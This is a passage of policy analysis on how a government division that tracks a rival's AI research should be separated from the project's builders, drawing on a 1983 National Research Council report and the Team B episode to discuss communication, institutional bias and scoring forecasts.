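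Separating the division from the builders has a drawback, because the builders know best which signs to look for. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council, which Hastings-Woodhouse cites, considered a similar problem with hazardous chemicals. It recommended a clear distinction between judging a risk and deciding what to do about it, but not entirely separate staff for the two jobs, because they might then communicate less. For the AI project's own risks, Hastings-Woodhouse prefers separate teams that meet often. The builders could answer technical questions from the division that tracks rivals in writing, without seeing or editing its estimate.

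The division could still develop its own interests. A military department may want a larger budget, as the US Air Force did in the 1950s, and an office that plans for crises may come to expect them. The division's leaders could also hire only people who already believed that China was ahead, repeating Team B's mistake. Hiring staff from outside the Defense Department and scoring the division's past forecasts would reduce these risks. Without a good source inside the rival's laboratories, the division would still have to guess how fast the research was speeding up, but it would have less reason than the builders to guess high.
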